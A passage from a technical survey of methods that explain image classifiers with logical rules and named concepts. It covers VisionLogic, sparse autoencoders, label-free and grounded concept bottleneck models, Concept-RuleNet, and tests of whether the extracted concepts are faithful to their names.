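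The explanation for a single image is the list of predicates that are true for it, joined by "and". The explanation for a class could join the combinations from all its training images by "or", but Geng and colleagues found that such exact rules can generalise poorly to new images. They instead list every predicate that was true for at least one training image of the class and sort the list by frequency. A class is a candidate for a new image only if its list includes every predicate that is true for the image. The method then chooses the candidate in whose list those predicates have the lowest average rank.

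Suppose predicates A, B and C are true for an image. In the list for "jay" they have ranks 1, 4 and 7, which average 4. In the list for "kite" they have ranks 12, 2 and 40, which average 18, so "jay" wins. If C is missing from the list for "vulture", that class is ruled out, however high A and B rank.

Geng and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with two convolutional networks (ResNet and ConvNet) and two transformers (ViT and Swin). They call fidelity "agreement". Readers can calculate the sixth column from the published figures.

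| Network | Predicates available | True per image | Listed per class | Agreement | Share of available predicates in a class list | Accuracy of the lists | Accuracy of the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 1,944 | 9.49 | 567.40 | 62.21% | 29% | 57.83% | 80.86% |
| ConvNet | 1,303 | 33.75 | 825.34 | 72.10% | 63% | 67.30% | 83.76% |
| ViT | 1,465 | 42.63 | 1,077.11 | 70.46% | 74% | 64.95% | 81.07% |
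| Swin | 1,460 | 53.58 | 1,226.54 | 69.67% | 84% | 64.56% | 81.47% |

Choosing the right class out of 1,000 for two thirds of the images is a considerable achievement for a method that uses only true-or-false values. However, the lists give a different class from the network on more than a quarter of images for ConvNet and more than a third for ResNet.

Geng and colleagues also report a corrected accuracy of 80.33% for ConvNet, and a corrected top-5 accuracy (the right class is among the first five) that is higher than the network's. They calculate these using only the 83.77% of images whose true class has all the image's predicates on its list. But the method always fails on the excluded images, and nobody can identify those images without knowing their true class. The network's figures include its failures, so the method's 67.30% accuracy on all images should be compared with the network's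 83.76%.

### Can anyone read an explanation of this size?

An explanation of a single ResNet decision has nine or ten predicates, few enough for a person to read. Explanations for the other three networks have 34 to 54, which exceeds the limit of 32 concepts that Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend.

The class explanations are far too long. ResNet's have 567 entries per class, or more than half a million for all 1,000 classes. For Swin, the list for an average class contains 84% of all predicates, so a predicate's presence on the list reveals almost nothing about the class, and the information is instead in how the predicates are ordered.

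A ranked list is also not a rule in the sense used so far, because it has no negation and does not specify which predicates an image must have. The score averages only over predicates that are true, so an image is not directly penalized for lacking the most typical predicate of a class. The list for "jay" is not enough to tell whether the method will return "jay", because the result also depends on the ranks in up to 999 other lists. In this respect the method resembles the output layer it replaces, which also adds up contributions and picks the class with the best total.

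Reading only the first ten entries may give a good impression of the class, but the agreement of 62% to 72% applies only to the full lists. Shortened lists would need a new measurement.

In the room experiments, the smallest rule sets fit on a few lines. NeSyFOLD's 131 conditions for ten kinds of room take patience to read, and ERIC's 626 for traffic signs are more than most people would study. Padalkar and colleagues point out that a long list is less of a problem when checking a single prediction, because a program can print just the rule that applied and the conditions that made it true. This gives a local explanation, but a global explanation still requires reading the whole set.

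### Finding meanings by covering parts of the image

VisionLogic's predicates start out as numbers, and Geng and colleagues name them by experiment. They cover part of an image with random noise and check whether the predicate turns false. If it does, the program tries smaller boxes until it finds a small region that still turns the predicate false when covered. It then replaces everything outside this region with noise and checks that the predicate stays true. People outline the object in the region and look for a concept that the results for several images have in common.

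This is stronger evidence than overlap with labelled pixels. A filter that responds to pillows might often highlight part of the bed, so an overlap score could name it "bed". Covering the pillow and the mattress separately would expose the mistake. In *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks*, Geng, Xu and colleagues (2025) had earlier used this kind of test to find that a ResNet recognises dogs by nose, legs and ears. They believed they were the first to describe a complex convolutional network with logical rules over concepts that people can understand, although ERIC's rule about crowds and grass is several years older.

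In the experiments, several units also had more than one meaning. In ResNet, predicate 1878 turns false when noise covers a fox's ears or the top of a church, possibly because both are triangular. Another predicate depends on both a squirrel's tail and its paws. Two different predicates can also depend on the same part, as with the fox's ears. Some predicates stay true when the researchers move the part elsewhere in the image, but the one for the squirrel's tail turns false.

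A unit with two meanings can still be useful in a rule. The network computes a single number for ears and church tops, so a rule that uses this number may match the network's behavior closely. But if someone labels the number "ears", that word can appear in the explanation for "church" and confuse readers.

The predicates at the top of a class list tend to represent the whole object. The top-ranked squirrel predicate stays true when the squirrel's head or tail is covered, but becomes false when the entire squirrel is covered. Few other classes share these predicates. So even in networks not trained to have class detectors, the most typical condition for "squirrel" is close to "there is a squirrel". Conditions about parts, such as the beak in the explanations for jays, vultures and kites, rank lower.

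### Splitting units into features

If a single unit has several meanings, a different set of units may serve better. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that translates a layer's activations into a longer list of "features", most of which are zero for any given input, and back again. In the version that Kim and colleagues use, the steps for a list of activations x are

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)), x̂ = W_dec z + b.

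The first multiplication produces a score for every feature. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero, and the second multiplication uses the remaining scores to compute x̂, an approximation of x. Training adjusts the weights W_enc and W_dec and the offset b to make x̂ as close to x as possible. Since only a few features can be active at once, each feature tends to represent one recurring pattern.

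Kim and colleagues trained such autoencoders on the layers of three vision transformers and labelled about 6,600 features by hand. In a blind test, both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field rated the features in every layer as easier to interpret than the transformer's own units. Features in early layers respond to colours, lines and corners. One detects L-shaped corners, but only those that fit into a single patch. A feature in a later layer responds to the foreheads of different animals. Features in the middle layers were the hardest to interpret, with meanings such as the gap between two objects or a vanishing point.

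They then connected features in successive layers into "circuits", graphs that show which features contribute to a class. To test a circuit, they replaced all the features outside it with typical values and measured how much of the class score remained. In a standard transformer, circuits of features preserved 94.1% of the score on average across circuit sizes, while circuits of ordinary units preserved 61.4%. These percentages measure the score for one class, not how often two models return the same class, so they are not fidelities. Circuits are also not rules, because they use continuous activations, with no threshold above which a feature counts as true.

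But the features have an advantage for building a surrogate, because an autoencoder learns to reproduce a network's activations without changing the network. Rules over its features could therefore be a surrogate for a transformer already in use. Padalkar and Gupta modelled their sparse concept layer on sparse autoencoders, but they trained it to separate classes, so its units need not correspond to anything in the original transformer. With TopK, a natural threshold is also available, since a feature can count as true whenever it is not zero.

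Three difficulties remain. Reconstructing a layer's activations from the features loses up to 15% of their variation. Rules that need positions would have to use the features of each patch, but Kim and colleagues average them over the image to keep their circuits small. Someone also still has to name the features.

Another method, ACE, also avoids relying on single units. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026) describes ACE as cutting images into segments and grouping those with similar activations, so that each group becomes a concept. A segment either belongs to a group or does not, and it has a position, so these groups could in principle provide the objects that relational rules need.

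### Describing a unit with a logical expression

A one-word name such as "ears" does not fully describe a unit that responds to two things. Researchers have extended Network Dissection to combinations of concepts joined by logical operators. Dalal and colleagues say this revealed both units with abstract meanings and units that respond to several unrelated things.

Concept induction finds such descriptions by a method close to inductive logic programming. Images that activate a unit strongly are the positive examples, and those that activate it weakly are the negative ones. Background knowledge lists what each image contains and how the categories relate, such as that a bed is a piece of furniture. A program then searches for an expression, such as "contains furniture and no plant", that covers the positive examples and excludes the negative ones. In earlier studies, researchers checked the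 expressions on newly collected images and obtained meaningful labels for the last hidden layer of a scene classifier.

Those studies used lists of objects, whereas Dalal and colleagues used measurements that need no human labels, such as edge strength and texture coarseness. They examined four convolutional networks on five sets of agricultural photographs, at three depths and with patches from five positions in the image. Statistical tests on held-out images confirmed 13,164 of 48,013 links between a unit and a measurement, or 27.4%.

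The confirmation rate averaged 40.2% in the middle of the networks but only 12.0% in the deep layers, where ERIC, NeSyFOLD and VisionLogic get their predicates. Measurements of edges and texture can be calculated without any labels, but they work worst in the layers whose units the rules contain. The low rate doesn't show that the deep units are meaningless, since they may respond to whole objects, which such measurements describe badly.

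## Can a vision-language model supply the symbols?

The methods described so far need people to label concepts in advance or to work out afterwards what a filter responds to. A vision-language model can do much of this work. It is a network trained on images together with text, so it can estimate how well a phrase such as "a red head" fits a photograph, even if nobody has labelled red heads for the task.

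Most of the work below uses or builds on CLIP, a vision-language model. One part of CLIP turns an image into a list of hundreds of numbers, and another turns a phrase into a list of the same length. To score a phrase on an image, CLIP multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. For example, with lists shortened to two numbers, if an image has (0.6, 0.8), "striped" has (0.8, 0.6) and "feathered" has (1, 0), then "striped" scores 0.96 and "feathered" scores 0.6.

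### The post-hoc concept bottleneck

A post-hoc concept bottleneck model is the kind that Schmalwasser and colleagues study, with a frozen network (the "backbone") and a class prediction that depends on concept scores alone. In symbols, the prediction is

h(π(a(x))).

Here a(x) stands for the backbone's activations on image x, π is a projection that turns them into concept scores, and h predicts the class from these scores. In surrogate terms, the backbone and π together are the symbol extractor, and h takes the place of the rule model.

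Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, built such a model without any human concept labels. Their Label-free CBM takes four steps:

1. A language model proposes concepts. GPT-3 lists the most important features of each class, the things most often seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. A program then deletes phrases longer than 30 characters, phrases too close to a class name or to each other, and concepts that CLIP hardly finds in the training images.
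2. CLIP scores every remaining concept on every training image. The program also records the backbone's activations on the same images.
3. For each concept, the program learns a weighted sum of the activations that rises and falls with CLIP's scores. It rescales both sets of values to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, cubes them and maximises their cosine similarity. Because of the cubing, an image three standard deviations above the mean counts as 27 and an image one above it as 1, so clear examples dominate. The program drops a concept if the similarity on validation images is below 0.45.
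4. A final layer learns to predict the class from the concept scores. A penalty sets most of its weights to zero, which leaves 25 to 35 concepts per class.

CLIP is needed only for training. A new image passes through the backbone, the projection and the final layer. In the ImageNet model, "citrus fruit" has a large weight for both "orange" and "lemon", and colours separate the two.

| Data set | Concepts | Standard network | With a sparse final layer, no concepts | Label-free CBM |
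|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 88.8% | 83.0% | 86.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 824 | 70.1% | 58.3% | 65.1% |
| CUB | 211 | 76.7% | 76.0% | 74.3% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 2,202 | 48.6% | 38.5% | 43.7% |
| ImageNet | 4,505 | 76.1% | 74.4% | 72.0% |

Losing about four percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet is a small sacrifice for a final layer with named inputs, but a surrogate needs fidelity, which the table doesn't measure. In step 4 the final layer learns from the true labels, so the result is a new classifier that shares its lower layers with the old one. On ImageNet, the accuracy figures imply only that the two agree on between 48% and 96% of images. For CIFAR and Places365 there was no old classifier to copy, because the backbones had been trained for other purposes.

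A simple fix is for step 4 to learn from the original network's outputs, as TREPAN does. *AnyBottle* (2026) partly does this. It trains an opaque "teacher" on the same backbone and adds concepts one at a time, looking for candidates where the teacher and the bottleneck disagree. However, it draws its concepts from an unsupervised pool, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder, so they don't come with names.

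### Adding an object detector

GPT-3 proposes concepts without seeing the images, and some of its suggestions for Label-free CBM, such as "loud music", are not visible. CLIP then scores each concept against the whole image, without locating it. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) replaces CLIP's scores with the output of Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts any phrase and draws boxes around matching regions. A concept counts as present if it has a box with a confidence above 0.15, and the program discards concepts that never get a box. The projection then learns to predict these yes-or-no labels from the activations. Some training images are cropped to a single box.

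Srivastava and colleagues also compare models with the same number of concepts per class. With five per class, VLG-CBM reaches 75.8% on CUB and 73.2% on ImageNet, while Label-free CBM reaches 53.5% and 60.3%. They show that training with 30 concepts and displaying the top five is not enough. When they deleted all but the five largest weights for each bird species, 49% of Label-free CBM's decisions changed, compared with 0.12% for VLG-CBM, which was trained with about five concepts per class from the start.

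Judged against the labels in CUB, Grounding DINO found 97% of the attributes that were present, but only 72% of those it reported were correct. Raising the confidence threshold to 0.20 lowered recall to 87% and left precision almost unchanged.

A less obvious weakness of the labelling procedure is that the detector checks each training image only for concepts that the language model listed for that image's true class. If "yellow head" is listed for only one species, the label is always false for images of other species, even if the bird has a yellow head. The labels therefore contain information about the class, like the majority-vote labels for CUB, and a projection trained on them may partly learn to recognise the species.

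### From weighted sums to rules

The final layer of these models computes weighted sums. Suppose it predicts "bedroom" when

bed + pillow − 2 × sink > 1.5.

If the concepts are either 0 or 1, only a room with a bed, a pillow and no sink passes, so the formula is the same as the bedroom rule from NeSyFOLD. If they are continuous scores, a room with a bed score of 1.8 passes even without a pillow, so the scores have to be binarized first.

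*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one way to get symbols from chest X-rays. GPT-4o proposes the concepts, a medical version of CLIP scores the images for each one, and two-means clustering splits each concept's scores into a high and a low group. For example, scores of 0.18, 0.20, 0.21, 0.28 and 0.30 form groups with means of about 0.20 and 0.29, so the boundary is near 0.24. No one has to choose a threshold, but the method makes two groups even if every image shows the concept or none does.

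Even with binary concepts, the rule equivalent to a sum can be far too long to write out. A condition like "at least 15 of these 30 concepts are true" would take about 155 million combinations joined by "or". TREPAN's m-of-n questions can express it in one line, but it is still hard to picture what it means. A better option is to drop the final layer and train a learner that prefers short rules to predict the classifier's outputs from the binary concepts.

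Relational rules also need positions. Grounding DINO's boxes give these positions, but VLG-CBM uses the boxes only to label and crop images. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) mentions a variant called SELF-CBM that predicts where in the image each concept is active.

### Concept-RuleNet

*Concept-RuleNet*, mentioned at the start for its notation, produces rules directly. It has three stages:

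1. A vision-language model describes a sample of training images from each class. This keeps the vocabulary close to what the images show. An earlier system, Symbol-LLM, gave its language model only the class names, and for basophils, a type of blood cell, it proposed "presence of allergic response", which no microscope image shows.
2. GPT-4o-mini turns the descriptions into symbols and joins up to three of them with "and" to form a rule. It also rates how plausible each rule is, and the system keeps those rated above 0.7.
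3. For a new image, a vision-language model answers a yes-or-no question about each symbol, and its probability of "yes" becomes the symbol's score. A rule scores as high as its weakest symbol, and a class as high as its best rule.

The system then averages the rule score with the vision-language model's own prediction. In the paper's example, the model gives "basophil" a probability of 0.48 and the best basophil rule scores 0.95. With equal weights, the combined score is 0.715.

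The table shows accuracy with LLaVA-1.6, the newest of the three general-purpose models in the main comparison.

| Data set | Model alone | With Symbol-LLM | With Concept-RuleNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BloodMNIST (blood cells) | 10.1% | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| DermaMNIST (skin) | 36.7% | 38.2% | 48.7% |
| UC Merced (satellite images) | 38.7% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| WHU (satellite images) | 27.3% | 28.4% | 28.4% |
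| iNaturalist (species) | 61.3% | 61.3% | 63.5% |

The rules usually help, but a system that misclassifies four out of five blood cells is unsuitable for medical use. Results worsened in five of six comparisons when a medical model, LLaVA-Med, answered the questions about symbols, according to the paper's own figures, although the paper reports improvements on both medical data sets. Only the combination of LLaVA-1.6 and DermaMNIST improved, from 48.7% to 66.3%.

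These rules are not a surrogate either. GPT-4o-mini writes them from descriptions and its general knowledge, without access to any classifier's outputs, and the final prediction combines them with an opaque model. They also seem weak on their own. On the UC Merced images, with a different vision-language model, accuracy fell from 57.3% to 48.0% when the weight given to the rules rose from 70% to 90%.

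No system yet seems to combine concepts from a vision-language model, rules learned from a classifier's outputs and a measurement of global fidelity. The closest systems from 2026 each do part of this. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026) has a multimodal model list the features of an image, write if-then rules from labelled examples and pick the rule that fits best, all to justify the model's own classification. *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (2026) learns first-order rules from images, but obtains its symbols by clustering and leaves rules about spatial information to future work. FLUENT (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, 2026) uses concept detectors trained on labelled examples to select the best-supported rule for an image from a set that experts have written.

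### Asking the classifier which objects are enough

Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026), in *Local-to-Global Logical Explanations for Deep Vision Models*, take their symbols from the image but test each one on the classifier, using only its class scores and not its activations. Each image comes with outlines of the objects in it. A set of objects is "sufficient" if blurring everything outside it leaves the classifier's score for the class at 95% or more of its original value. A sufficient set is minimal if no smaller set within it is sufficient.

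Take an invented bedroom photograph with a score of 10 for "bedroom":

| Objects left visible | Score | Sufficient (9.5 or more)? |
|---|---|---|
| Bed | 9.7 | yes |
| Pillow | 4.0 | no |
| Lamp | 2.5 | no |
| Pillow and lamp | 9.6 | yes |

The explanation for this photograph is "bed, or pillow and lamp". The bed and lamp together would also be sufficient, but the lamp is redundant. Trying every combination takes too long when an image has many objects, so the program adds one object at a time and keeps only the three most promising sets.

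To extend its explanations from single images to a whole class, it collects the minimal sets from all images the classifier assigns to that class, then repeatedly picks the set that explains the most images not yet explained. A second algorithm builds one ordered list for all classes, in which the first matching set determines the class. At each step it chooses the set that causes the fewest errors, breaking ties in favor of the set that covers the most new images.

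Vasu and colleagues tested the lists on the ten largest scene classes of ADE20K and on Pascal-Parts, which has labelled object parts. On ADE20K, the list gave the same class as the network for 73.5% of validation images with VGG-19 and 75.7% with a vision transformer. On Pascal-Parts, the figures were 50.3% and 53.5%. These figures already measure agreement with the network, including its mistakes, so there is no reason to divide them by the network's accuracy. Vasu and colleagues apparently do this when they say that the 75.7% "corresponds to explaining about 85%" of the transformer's behaviour, since the transformer is right about 90% of the time.

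The transformer's explanation for "bedroom" begins with "bed" (26% of bedroom images), "wall and bed" (25%), "wall and background" (7%), "wall and sofa" (5%) and "wall" (4%). Vasu and colleagues explain that a bed alone is enough for the classifier in some images, while in others it also needs the wall. Whether "bed" explains a photograph therefore depends on a test with the classifier as well as on what the photograph contains. Read as ordinary logic, the formula would make any room with a wall a bedroom, and "wall and bed" would be superfluous after "bed". The formula summarizes such tests well, but a reader who knows only that a new photograph contains a wall can't use it to predict the classifier's output.

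The formulas also contain no negation, such as "no sink", because the method only tests which visible objects are enough for the classifier's prediction. They contain no relations because the method never moves the objects. People outlined the objects in these experiments, but Vasu and colleagues point out that segmentation models such as Segment Anything can do this automatically. An outside model could then supply the objects, while the classifier would still determine which ones matter.

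### Symbols from inside and outside the classifier

A symbol extractor can use the classifier's activations or the image alone. The concept detectors of Rabold and colleagues use activations, so a successful nose detector shows that the network holds information about noses. If a separate vision-language model detects a nose, that shows only that the image contains one, and the classifier may have no representation of noses.

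| Method | Who proposes the names | Where the values come from for a new image | What the last step learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | Language model | Classifier's activations | True labels |
| VLG-CBM | Language model | Classifier's activations | True labels |
| Concept-RuleNet | Vision-language and language models | Image, through a vision-language model | Language model's judgement |
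| Vasu and colleagues | People | Image, then tests on the classifier | Classifier's scores |

Label-free CBM takes its concept names and training scores from outside the classifier but computes its concept values from the classifier's activations. If the layer holds no information about a concept, no weighted sum of its activations will track CLIP's scores, and step 3 will drop the concept. The remaining concepts describe information in the layer, but that information may not affect the output. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and Jones, 2026) ties the concepts more closely to the classifier. It uses CLIP to map where each named concept appears in the image, keeps these maps fixed, and learns a pattern of activations for each concept so that the maps and patterns together reconstruct the classifier's activations. Inserting and deleting the resulting concepts affects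 the classifier's decisions. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis, 2025) converts a frozen classifier into a concept bottleneck model without CLIP and without training a final layer on labels, and applies the method to more than 40 classifiers.

Symbols from a vision-language model can still give a surrogate high fidelity. The ceiling described earlier is high whenever the classifier mostly gives the same class to images with the same description, however it arrives at that class.

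Suppose a classifier outputs "ship" whenever it detects open water. A test set has 500 photographs of ships, ten of them in dry dock, and 500 other photographs, ten of which show open water. An outside model detects whether each photograph shows a hull, and the surrogate's rule is "ship if hull". The rule's output differs from the classifier's only on these twenty photographs, so its fidelity is 98%, even though the classifier doesn't use hulls. On photographs from a shipyard with no water in view, the two outputs would differ for every ship.

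Rules that use outside symbols can also have high fidelity simply because the rules and the classifier are both accurate, as with NeSyFOLD's bathrooms and bedrooms. Rules that always give the true class would still disagree with the classifier on every image it gets wrong, and those are the images an auditor most wants explained. Reporting fidelity separately for misclassified images would reveal this problem, since these rules would score 0% there. Inside symbols have an advantage on such images because a detector that reads the classifier's activations may make the same mistake, such as taking a shadow for a nose, and the rule can then reproduce the error.

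### Parts, counts and relations

A rule such as "the nose is above the mouth" depends on several labels at once, so small error rates add up. Grounding DINO has a recall of 97% on bird attributes. If errors were independent, it would find all the parts needed for a three-part rule in about 91% of the images that contain them. At 87% recall, it would do so in about 66%. False detections are the bigger problem at its usual setting. If each reported part is real 72% of the time, both parts of a reported pair are real only about half the time. The detector may be better than these figures because CUB's own labels contain mistakes, and a nose is probably easier to find than a rufous belly.

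Duplicate detections can also make counts wrong. If a detector draws two boxes around one eye, a rule that requires two eyes will accept a face with only one.

Relations can be labelled in two ways. One is to ask a vision-language model whether, for example, the nose is above the mouth. *Concept-RuleNet* avoids this and extracts only simple attributes, citing research from 2023 which found that such models identify attributes well but are less effective with the relations between them. Multimodal models have changed a great deal since then, so that finding is a reason to test a current model before relying on it, but not to rule out all of them. The other way is to ask the model only for the parts and calculate the relation from their boxes, as Rabold and colleagues do with masks. This confines errors to the detection of parts, and anyone can inspect the definition of "above". It works for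 positions and sizes but not for relations such as "holds" or "supports", which depend on more than coordinates.

Boxes and masks may also make errors easier to trace. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) hides parts of retinal photographs and fits a local model that predicts the resulting change in confidence for each concept. The fit was more consistent for a segmentation model, which outlines blood vessels and the optic disc, than for a vision-language model. According to the paper, this is because a verbal answer may not correspond to a precise region of the image.

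Mirhaji and colleagues handle unreliable labels by measuring their error rates and including them in the calculation. Suppose 30% of bee photographs show pollen on the hind legs, and the detector reports pollen in 97% of those and in 16% of the others. When it reports pollen, a rule that requires pollen gets a factor of 0.30 × 0.97 = 0.291, and a rule that requires its absence gets 0.70 × 0.16 = 0.112, where strict logic would give 0. FLUENT multiplies such factors for a rule's concepts and adds the alternatives where a rule contains "or". It then multiplies the result by how often the classifier gives images of the rule's class the same answer it gave the current image.

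The score includes the classifier's answer, so a match between the selected rule and that answer is not independent evidence that the rule is right. Estimating the error rates also requires images whose concepts people have labelled, though far fewer than a whole training set. Spatial relations can first be checked without labels. Mirroring a photograph turns every correct "left of" into "right of" and leaves "above" unchanged. A model whose answers don't follow this pattern is not reading positions from the image.

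## Do the extracted symbols mean what their names say?

Mirroring a photograph can test "left of", but no such trick tests "beak". To find out whether a predicate called "beak" responds to beaks, somebody has to compare it with images in which the beaks are known. High fidelity is no substitute, as an invented example shows:

| Photograph | Beak visible | Twig visible | Predicate "beak" | Classifier |
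|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin on a twig | yes | yes | true | bird |
| Sparrow on a twig, facing away | no | yes | true | bird |
| Duck on a pond | yes | no | false | other |
| Cat on a sofa | no | no | false | other |

The rule "bird if beak" agrees with the classifier on all four photographs, so its fidelity is 100%. But a person who reads the rule and looks for beaks predicts the classifier's answer correctly only for the robin and the cat, because the predicate named "beak" responds to twigs. If the predicate had been named "twig", the reader could have seen from the rule that the classifier may be recognising birds by their perches.

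*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) bases its definition of interpretability on this kind of comparison. A person can either run the model and translate its output into words, or translate the model's inputs into words and work out the answer from those. If both routes always give the same answer, the model is interpretable to that person. The translation must be sound, meaning that the variable and its name apply to the same objects. "Beak" is an unsound translation here because it is wrong for the sparrow and the duck.

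Real concept detectors have similar faults. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, describe a study in which heatmaps for individual concepts covered the background as well as the relevant part. In another study, models still gave values for a part that researchers had completely hidden. A detector can produce such values by guessing from the rest of the bird. Training on the majority-vote labels for CUB reinforces this guessing, because the labels include parts that are out of sight.

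### A definition of faithfulness

Schmalwasser and colleagues call the match between detectors and concepts "faithfulness" and define it for post-hoc concept bottleneck models. The projection π, which turns the network's activations a(x) into concept scores, is faithful if it minimises

E[L(π(a(x)), c)],

where c is the list of true concepts for image x, L measures the error, and E is the average over the images of the task. A detector that recognises stripes perfectly on fabric samples is therefore unfaithful if it fails on the animals that the classifier has to label.

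The definition leaves out the final prediction, and it requires only the best projection of a given form. If a layer contains hardly any information about beaks, even the best weighted sum of its activations will often predict them incorrectly. Someone building a surrogate therefore also needs to know how large the remaining error is.

### Why meaningless concepts can predict well

Researchers usually judge concept bottleneck models by how accurately they predict the class. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that this accuracy reveals little about the concepts, because the final classifier can sometimes reconstruct the original activations from meaningless concept scores.

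Take a layer with three activations in which the third is always the sum of the first two, so a = (z₁, z₂, z₁ + z₂). Two numbers are enough to describe such a list. Now choose two concept vectors at random, say (1, −1, 2) and (2, 1, −1), and call them "striped" and "feathered". Their scores are

striped = z₁ − z₂ + 2(z₁ + z₂) = 3z₁ + z₂

feathered = 2z₁ + z₂ − (z₁ + z₂) = z₁.

From these scores, anyone can recover z₁ = feathered and z₂ = striped − 3 × feathered, and with them all three activations. If the network's score for "zebra" is the sum of the activations, it equals

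2 × striped − 4 × feathered.

For the activations (2, 1, 3), the network's score is 6. The concept scores are 7 and 2, so the formula gives 2 × 7 − 4 × 2, which is also 6. The two familiar words that seem to explain the network are arbitrary, even though the formula reproduces the network exactly.

The general argument has the same steps. Suppose that a layer has d activations but that m numbers z are enough to describe them, so that a = Uz for a fixed matrix U. Random concept vectors form the rows of a matrix P, and the concept scores are c = σ(Pa), where σ is a function that can be undone. Undoing σ gives PUz. If there are at least m concepts, the matrix PU almost certainly loses no information about z, so its pseudoinverse (PU)⁺ recovers z, and multiplying by U restores the activations:

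a = U(PU)⁺σ⁻¹(c).

If the network's last layer applies a weighted sum W and then the usual conversion into probabilities, a final classifier that applies W to these restored activations returns exactly the network's prediction.

In real networks, activations may lie near a curved surface instead of in a flat subspace. Schmalwasser and colleagues extend the argument to this case with a version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about random projections. The number of random concepts needed to preserve distances grows in proportion to m but only with the logarithm of d, so it can be much smaller than the number of activations. The final classifier then has to be flexible enough to learn the inverse.

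They tested the prediction on CUB, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a synthetic data set called Elements by drawing concept vectors at random, freezing them and training only the final layer. As the number of vectors grew, the error in reconstructing the activations fell and accuracy approached that of the network without a bottleneck. Models with concepts from Broden, from the knowledge base ConceptNet or from GPT-3.5 were only slightly more accurate than models with the same number of random concepts.

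### Do random concepts also work as true-or-false symbols?

The reconstruction needs exact scores. In the example, a threshold of 1 would turn both 7 and 2 into "true", and nobody could recover the activations (2, 1, 3) from those two values. The proof therefore doesn't cover the binary symbols of a rule-based surrogate.

But predicting a class doesn't require exact activations, and many true-or-false values together can contain a lot of information. Suppose each predicate is true when a random weighted sum of the activations is above zero. The probability that such a predicate differs between two images equals the angle between their lists of activations divided by 180 degrees. If the angle is 60 degrees, about a third of the predicates will differ. With 300 predicates, the number that differ will usually be between 84 and 116, which gives a good estimate of the angle. With six predicates,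 the number could easily be anything from zero to four.

Hundreds of meaningless predicates could therefore still support accurate predictions if the rule model combines most of them. This matters for methods such as VisionLogic, which uses more than 1,000 predicates. Its predicates are not random, but its agreement with the classifier is weak evidence that their names are right.

Short rules are much less vulnerable to this problem, because a few random predicates would rarely reproduce the classifier's decisions. In a layer with 512 activations, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.04 with any particular direction, such as the one that separates bedrooms from bathrooms. A five-condition rule set with high fidelity therefore probably uses predicates with some real connection to the classes, although their names may still be wrong, as in the twig example. Relational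 rules are even harder to satisfy by chance, since a random vector is unlikely to track the position of a nose across many images.

A simple control would replace the named concept vectors with the same number of random ones, apply thresholds, learn new rules and compare their fidelity on new images with that of the original rules. Nobody seems to have published this test for binary predicates. If the random version did nearly as well, fidelity would be no reason to trust the names.

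### A test with known concepts

To measure faithfulness directly, Schmalwasser and colleagues used Elements, whose images show objects with a known shape, colour and texture, such as a red striped square. They trained a small convolutional network on images with several objects and froze it. They then gave the concept models a different task, assigning images of single objects to 36 classes.

The concept detectors learned either from correctly labelled examples of different kinds or from labels that a vision model produced for the task's own images. The experiment included the large vision models CLIP, Grounding DINO and DINOv3. For each set of detectors, the researchers compared two final classifiers. One learned to predict the class from the detectors' scores. The other, which they call the oracle, applied the best rule for the true concepts, as a person who trusted the names would.

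| What the detectors learned from | Concept accuracy on the task | Learned classifier | Oracle classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single objects, as in the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
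| CLIP's labels | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3's labels | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO's labels | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The learned classifier is nearly perfect in every row, so its accuracy can't be used to judge the concepts. The oracle does hardly better with Grounding DINO's labels than it would by guessing, which would be right 2.8% of the time.

Concept accuracy can also mislead. Grounding DINO's 85% is well above CLIP's 56%, probably because most concepts are absent from any one image. If the 36 classes combined four shapes, three colours and three textures, a detector that marked every concept absent would be right about seven of the ten concepts and never identify an object. Schmalwasser and colleagues report that Grounding DINO had trouble finding the concepts at all, which they attribute to its training on natural photographs, since the test images show geometric shapes on a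 white background. The 4% is therefore not an estimate of how it would do on images of birds or bedrooms.

In the second row, 30% of the yes-or-no answers were wrong, even though the concept vectors were almost identical to the correct ones (cosine similarity 0.97) and the oracle was right 99% of the time. The scores probably ranked the images correctly, but the threshold was in the wrong place. A weighted sum can tolerate this, but it is a problem for anyone who needs binary symbols, because a logical rule would receive the wrong answers.

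Cosine similarity is less useful in the last four rows because it was between 0.02 and 0.05 for all of them, including the detectors with 98% concept accuracy.

### Concept images that differ from the task

The fourth row shows the first of two causes of unfaithfulness that Schmalwasser and colleagues identify. The detectors recognised concepts 98% of the time in abstract patterns but only 77% in the task's images. "Striped" meant the same in both sets, but the images looked different, so their activations fell in different regions and the detectors' boundary no longer fitted. Statisticians call this covariate shift. Detectors trained on Broden may fail in the same way when applied to a classifier of birds or X-rays.

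An existing theorem about learning from one data set and predicting on another limits the damage:

error on the task ≤ error on the concept data + ½d + Ω + λ.

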